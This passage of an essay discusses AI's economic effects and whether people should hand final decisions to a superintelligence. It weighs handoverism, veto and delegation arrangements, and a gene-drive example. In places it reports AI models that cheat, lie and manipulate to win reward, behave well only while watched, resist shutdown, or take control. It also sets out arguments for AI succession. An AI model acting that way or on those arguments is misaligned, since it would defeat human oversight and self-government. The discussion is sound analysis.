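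Property rights depend on courts and police to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments have seized property and revoked rights even when they needed their citizens. A government that no longer needed its citizens might be tempted to seize a large fund. Voting rights face the same danger, but the evidence from oil states gives some reason for hope, since it doesn't show that rich democracies usually collapse when they find a new source of income.

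Ownership also does more for people's comfort than for their influence. Suppose a family's income from shares doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. The family can buy twice as much, but its share of total spending falls by 98%, so producers have far less reason to care what it wants. Many people would happily accept this. But if a stake in the economy includes some power over where it goes, they would lose much of that power.

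People may also prefer other people for some jobs. Chess fans still pay to watch human players, even though a phone can beat them, and Restrepo lists hospitality and live performance among the work that might stay human. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would want a human teacher, but they doubt anyone would have a reason to fund the school. Parents can fund it themselves if they own shares or receive a public income, so demand for human workers depends on customers having money from other sources.

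### Slow adoption and the employment figures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the economy will change this quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish progress in AI methods from adoption, which requires companies to reorganise work, train staff and deal with regulators. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to be redesigned around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

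They also expect human work to shift towards controlling AI, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to supervising machines. People would remain necessary, and institutions would have time to adapt. Fast adoption at AI companies is some evidence against this, but software firms can adopt AI more easily than hospitals or building sites can. The experience of code reviewers also suggests that people in control jobs may approve work they haven't read. Such jobs could last for decades if the law required them, but the people in them would still have little influence over the results.

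We can't yet tell from the employment figures which view is right. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their report begins "No Widespread Displacement". Young people in these jobs seem to be having a hard time, but this comparison alone can't rule out other causes, such as overhiring a few years earlier.

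Even if we could measure AI's effect perfectly, it would fit several of these theories. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that a new technology hurts some workers early on. Kulveit and colleagues include a simulation in which wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before full automation, so good figures today wouldn't refute them. Labour's share of income would be more informative over time, but economies can automate a lot of work before that share falls far. All these figures measure whether employers need people. To find out whether governments would serve people whom nobody needs, we would have to see how governments spend their money once they no longer depend on taxing wages.

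## Handing decisions to a superintelligence: whether people should give up the final say

People could lose their influence gradually without anyone deciding that they should, or they could give it up on purpose. Either would be a *handover*, the transfer of final decisions about the future from people to AI systems. A handover to an AI that might turn on us is easy to reject, but it is harder to judge whether people should keep the final say over a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field) if it shared human values and made better decisions than people do.

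### The dispute over "handoverism"

On 22 October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks people share this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, whether or not they like it. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website as his personal opinion. In early November Sam Altman wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

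In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described meeting an employee of a big AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but he saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo reports that people already had a name, "handoverism", for the view that humanity should survive but let AI direct its future. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her conversations show that some people there hold this view, but not how many.

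On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity should, in many cases, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. The article also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. Altman was probably responding to that passage in his November post, which rejected a future in which people do whatever AI systems consider worthy of reward. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge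 even if they made worse decisions, and Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called the charge "absurd" the same day, in a long post that Zvi reprints. He doubts the claim, made since ancient times, that autocracy makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Even if it were true, he wrote, we should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and he applies the same argument to government by AI. But he often favours letting AI do tasks by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, though he wants limits on letting it build its own successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Zvi found that the post matched everything he knew Amodei had said in public.

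Castro (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that governing people and doing their work are becoming harder to separate. Suppose a hospital has one liver and two patients who need it. An AI system that predicts how long each would live with the transplant is doing a task. If it also decides how much priority to give the younger patient, it is settling a question of fairness that people normally decide through public rules. A hospital that always follows the system's ranking has handed over both the prediction and the decision about fairness, possibly without noticing.

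Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a deeper objection to Amodei himself, that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build this technology at all. The same objection applies to OpenAI.

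In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and Brockman write that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would restrict even an AI that nobody suspected of bad intentions. But they give no threshold, so we can't tell what OpenAI would refuse to build.

Zvi also opposes handover, but writes in his weekly newsletter that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He expects strong pressure to let a superintelligence decide once one exists, and thinks every alternative he knows of is either worse or would not last, so he would not build one. Boaz Barak, whose proposal Zvi respects, hopes that monitoring will let people control their AI systems and that well-behaved systems will stay far enough ahead to contain dangerous ones. But Barak thinks people will lose control on the current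 path.

Zvi is right about the proposals made so far. Saying that people won't hand over control doesn't explain how they will keep it. Not building superintelligence is also only the start of a plan, because someone would have to stop every company and country from building it.

### What a final say is for

Some reasons for people to keep the final say are *instrumental*, meaning that doing so leads to better results. People might, for instance, correct an AI's mistakes or find out that its values differ from theirs before it does something irreversible. Other reasons are *intrinsic*, meaning that it matters who decides even if the results are no better.

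The instrumental reasons depend on a few quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the AI's values are so bad that a permanent handover would ruin the future. Let *r* be the chance that people with the final say would notice this and stop the AI in time, and let *c* be the share of the future's value that people would lose by overruling good decisions. If all three are small, keeping the final say gives a better expected result roughly when

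*q* × *r* > *c*.

If *q* is 5%, *r* is 50% and *c* is 1%, people gain 2.5% and lose 1% by keeping the final say, so they should keep it. If the AI is so far ahead that *r* is only 10%, they gain 0.5% and still lose 1%, so they should give it up, at least on these grounds. Human ignorance therefore makes a handover more dangerous and the final say less useful. This is a good reason not to build an AI that people can't follow, but it doesn't much help people who already have one.

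In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) gives reasons to think *q* is large. He sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, though he was speaking for himself in these lectures. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. This is one expert's judgement about a reckless case, but it makes a value of *q* near zero hard to defend today.

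A good record wouldn't be enough to show that people should give an AI the final say. If an AI makes *n* independent decisions without a serious error, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 decisions without a serious error, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean about 30 serious errors in the next 10,000. The calculation also assumes that later decisions resemble earlier ones. An AI might behave well while people can overrule it and differently once they can't, and nobody can test for that before giving up the power to overrule it.

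Suppose people know the AI is reliable. Then *q* is zero, so a veto would catch no serious mistakes, and the instrumental reasons for keeping it disappear. The AI would still have to find out what people want, but it could ask them without giving them the power to refuse.

The intrinsic reasons for people to keep the final say are stronger. If a thirty-year-old woman's mother reliably picks better jobs, flats and boyfriends for her than she picks for herself, she might be wise to take her mother's advice, but her mother would wrong her by taking over the decisions. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. A reliable superintelligence would easily pass this test. But Raz made an exception for matters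 in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Choosing a husband is clearly such a matter, unlike calculating a dose of medicine. People who accept Raz's view could still disagree about handover, because they could dispute whether the direction of a civilisation falls under the exception.

Even if a well-meaning AI left people in charge, the philosopher Philip Pettit would probably not be satisfied. His *Republicanism* (1997) argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By the same argument, people who govern themselves only because a superintelligence allows it have no authority of their own. One reply is that if the AI will certainly never interfere, it is hard to say what these people lack in practice.

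What people would lose in a handover also depends on how much self-government they have now. A rice farmer in Laos, which has one legal party, has almost no say over the world's future, so a handover would take less from her than from the head of an AI company. But she or her children might win a say later, and a permanent handover would remove that chance.

If a superintelligence were reliable, responsibility would be a weaker reason for people to keep the final say, but it would still be a reason. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, wants every high-stakes AI action that affects bystanders to be traceable to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. Much of the purpose is to deter carelessness and compensate victims, which matters less when accidents are rare. People might also value being the ones who answer for what their society does. But an official who signs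 plans he can't understand wouldn't meet Ball's requirement, so a signature alone doesn't preserve responsibility.

Achievement is a reason for people to contribute, not to have the final say. A president who signs a peace treaty that an AI system designed and negotiated has not achieved much, even though the final decision was hers.

Ball also argues from history. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he said at Harvard that people built civilisation and are therefore entitled to go on directing it, even if AI systems "join that conversation", an attitude he calls "human chauvinism". The article agrees with his conclusion but objects that he doesn't explain what is valuable about human life. The objection seems right, since we don't think that the descendants of a country's founders should rule it forever. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland,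 defends the same view on religious grounds. He told Axios that in Genesis God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". His argument will persuade only people who accept the scripture and read it as he does.

Self-government is therefore the strongest reason to keep the final say over an AI that people know to be reliable. Ball would give up some security and economic growth to protect individual autonomy.

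### The case for letting go

Supporters of handover think people may lose far too much by keeping the final say. If an AI system would prevent more deaths than a human government, people die because the government is still in charge. The supporters Mills describes compare this with self-driving cars. They argue that once cars clearly drive more safely than people, it would be irrational, or even unethical, for people to insist on driving as much as before.

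The blogger Scott Alexander takes the argument further in an essay that Teslo quotes. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned with human values, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Any order people gave it would come from minds that understand less than it does. An order that matched the AI's existing plans would change nothing, and one that conflicted with them would probably make things worse by people's own standards. An AI that shared those standards would also know how much people value their freedom, and could leave them as much of it as they would want after careful thought.

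Human vetoes would do the most harm where the AI's advantage is greatest, because its best plans might look wrong to people. For example, grandmasters with a veto might well have blocked the surprising queen retreat played by the chess program AlphaZero.

Rivalry adds to the pressure to give up the final say, because a country that waits for its parliament may lose to one that obeys its AI immediately. Amodei has made a version of this argument, saying that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon says that organisations come to give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal, because doing so has been the best predictor of success for decades.

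Others think AI systems could deserve to take over. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots our "mind children" and argued in *Robot* (1999) that we should give them every advantage, as good parents would, and step aside when we can no longer contribute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI successors rather than resist them. He considers succession inevitable because no single authority can decide for all of humanity, somebody will eventually build superintelligence, and the most intelligent agents tend to gain power. Teslo also quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes people as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role.

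These arguments for handover are weaker against a compromise in which people follow the AI's advice in nearly every case but keep the right to refuse. That would secure most of the benefit, and society would accept the deaths caused by bad refusals in order to keep governing itself. A supporter of handover can reply that the people who died may not have agreed to die for a principle. This is the hardest objection to answer, but democracies already accept a similar tradeoff. Few people would abolish elections even if a study showed that appointed experts would cut the death rate slightly.

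The argument from rivalry explains why people might lose control, but it doesn't show that they should want to. Competitors who would all prefer to keep control have a reason to make an agreement, and a superintelligence better than any diplomat could help them write and monitor one. They would have to agree before one of them expected to win outright. Teslo says some people building AI want an outside force to stop them, because they can't stop alone.

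The comparison between AI systems and children is flawed in a few ways. We don't know whether AI systems have experiences. If they have none, a future containing only them would be good for nobody, however impressive their work. Even if they do, parents don't lose the vote or have to leave the house when their children become wiser than they are. Worthy heirs might deserve some power, but not all of it. Most people have also never agreed to leave the world to machines, even if an engineer thinks the machines deserve it.

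### One decision under five arrangements

People who agree that humans should keep the final say might mean different things by it. Suppose a superintelligence proposes to release mosquitoes with a *gene drive*, a genetic change that nearly all of an insect's offspring inherit instead of the usual half. The change would spread until it wiped out the main mosquito species that carry malaria in Africa. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children. The AI predicts that the disease will almost vanish from Africa within ten years and that other wildlife will hardly suffer. Nobody can undo the release once the mosquitoes have spread.

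| Human role | What people must understand | Whether people can take power back |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each major decision | Each plan, or at least what is at stake in it | They never gave it up |
| Setting a constitution | Their own values, and how an AI might interpret the rules | Yes, if they can amend the rules and someone else judges breaches |
| Holding a veto | Enough to find the bad plans among many | For plans they stop in time |
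| Delegating for a fixed term | Whether results have been good | At the end of the term, if they can still manage without the AI |
| Living under the AI's care without a say | Nothing | No |

If people approve each major decision, the African governments concerned must sign before the release. If they take six months to study the plan and the AI was right, the delay will cause about 300,000 deaths.

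Under a constitution, people would have written rules years earlier, perhaps including one against exterminating a species without the consent of the countries where it lives. They could write that rule without knowing anything about mosquitoes. But the AI could propose to kill 99.9% of the mosquitoes and argue that this is not extermination, so a court that doesn't depend on the AI would have to interpret the rule. Who writes the constitution also matters. Obsolete reports that Anthropic and a non-profit once asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with the answers.

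If governments held a veto, the AI might announce the release and go ahead after 60 days unless they objected. This is quicker, but silence would count as consent. If the AI made 1,000 major proposals a year and a team needed a month to study each one, governments would need 84 full-time teams to study them all. They would probably study a few and let the rest through.

Suppose instead that governments put the AI in charge of public health for ten years. They could judge it as voters judge a minister, by whether fewer children died, without following its reasoning. This would work well for hospital budgets, which the next administrator can change, but badly for the gene drive, because the species would still be gone when the term ended. Governments would also need to keep enough doctors and officials who can run a health service without the AI, or they would have to renew its term.

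In the last arrangement, the AI releases the mosquitoes at once and people learn about it from the news. If the AI is as reliable as we have assumed, this saves the most lives. According to Mills, Elon Musk has compared people's position after superintelligence to that of "pet Labradors". People in that position could have pleasant lives if they were treated kindly, but they would have no say in important decisions about how they live.

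Requiring people's approval is slow mainly because officials have to check whether the AI is right. If they already know it is, they only need to ask people whether they want the species gone, and parents in a village that loses children every rainy season might answer in an afternoon. Letting people decide can therefore take far less time than checking the AI for mistakes. People could reserve approval for irreversible decisions, delegate reversible ones for fixed terms, and set out in a constitution which decisions belong in each group. But if the AI might be wrong or dishonest, officials would still need the six months to check its work.

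All of these arrangements except the last also depend on people being able to enforce their rights. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist only on paper. If AI systems control the police, the power stations and the computers they run on, parliament may have little power to enforce its right to end the AI's term. Christiano also argues that shutting down AI systems is harder than it sounds.

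People could give up the final say without noticing, for instance if they kept a veto over an AI's proposals but stopped reading them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated. Such reports could show that a handover was under way, though they couldn't reverse it.

### Whether chosen projects are enough

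People with a secure final say might still have very little to do. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them. He is more worried about machines taking over science, medicine and moral improvement. If a machine cures every disease, people enjoy good health but no longer help bring it about. They could become recipients of benefits who rarely act for themselves.

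Danaher compares two responses to human obsolescence. In a *cyborg utopia*, people merge with technology to stay useful, which has the same problems as the brain implants Musk favours. In a *virtual utopia*, which Danaher prefers, people stop competing with machines and devote themselves to games and other activities with no practical importance. He relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she uses a club because she wants the challenge. A robot that plays better doesn't spoil her game, because she can still develop skill, make friends and achieve something difficult.

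Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). Under what he calls *shallow redundancy*, people don't need jobs but still have practical reasons to cook, exercise or teach their children. Under *deep redundancy*, those reasons disappear too. For example, if a drug keeps a man fitter than running would and a robot reads bedtime stories better than he does, he needs another reason to run or read aloud.

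Bostrom thinks people could still feel great pleasure, have rich experiences, and do some things for their own sake. They could also adopt *artificial purposes*, goals that require their own effort, such as climbing a mountain without help. And their ties to other people and traditions could give them reasons to act that no machine can satisfy. Suppose a girl wants her grandfather to bake her birthday cake. Even if a machine could bake a better one, he has a real reason to bake, because she wants a cake that he made.

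The grandfather's project partly answers the worry that chosen projects are arbitrary, because he can't easily drop it while the girl is counting on him. A golfer can drop her goal the day after she adopts it, and if she stays home she disappoints only herself and perhaps a few friends, whereas a patient may suffer if a nurse stays home. But nobody's life depends on the grandfather's cake, and a person who most wanted to cure diseases has lost something that neither golf nor baking replaces.

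Chess players show that people will work hard at something a machine does much better, though they chose chess and can earn money or admiration from it. We know much less about people who lose work they thought important. In a study that Zvi summarises, Anthropic followed about 2,000 Claude users and found that their sense of their own abilities fell slightly over six months, especially among young adults. Those who saw AI as extending their abilities tended to report greater well-being, and those who felt resigned to using it reported less. But people who already felt well may have been more optimistic about AI, and these users still lived in a world that needed them.

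People who had handed over every important decision could still do most of what Bostrom and Danaher recommend. They could enjoy a game of golf, for example, without having a say in the future of civilisation. But some of the projects people care about most are attempts to change how they live together, such as campaigning for a law or deciding with neighbours what to build on an empty site. These projects have real consequences only if people's decisions take effect. If a superintelligence could overrule the neighbours whenever it had a better idea, their meetings would also be a game, and they might not have agreed to that.
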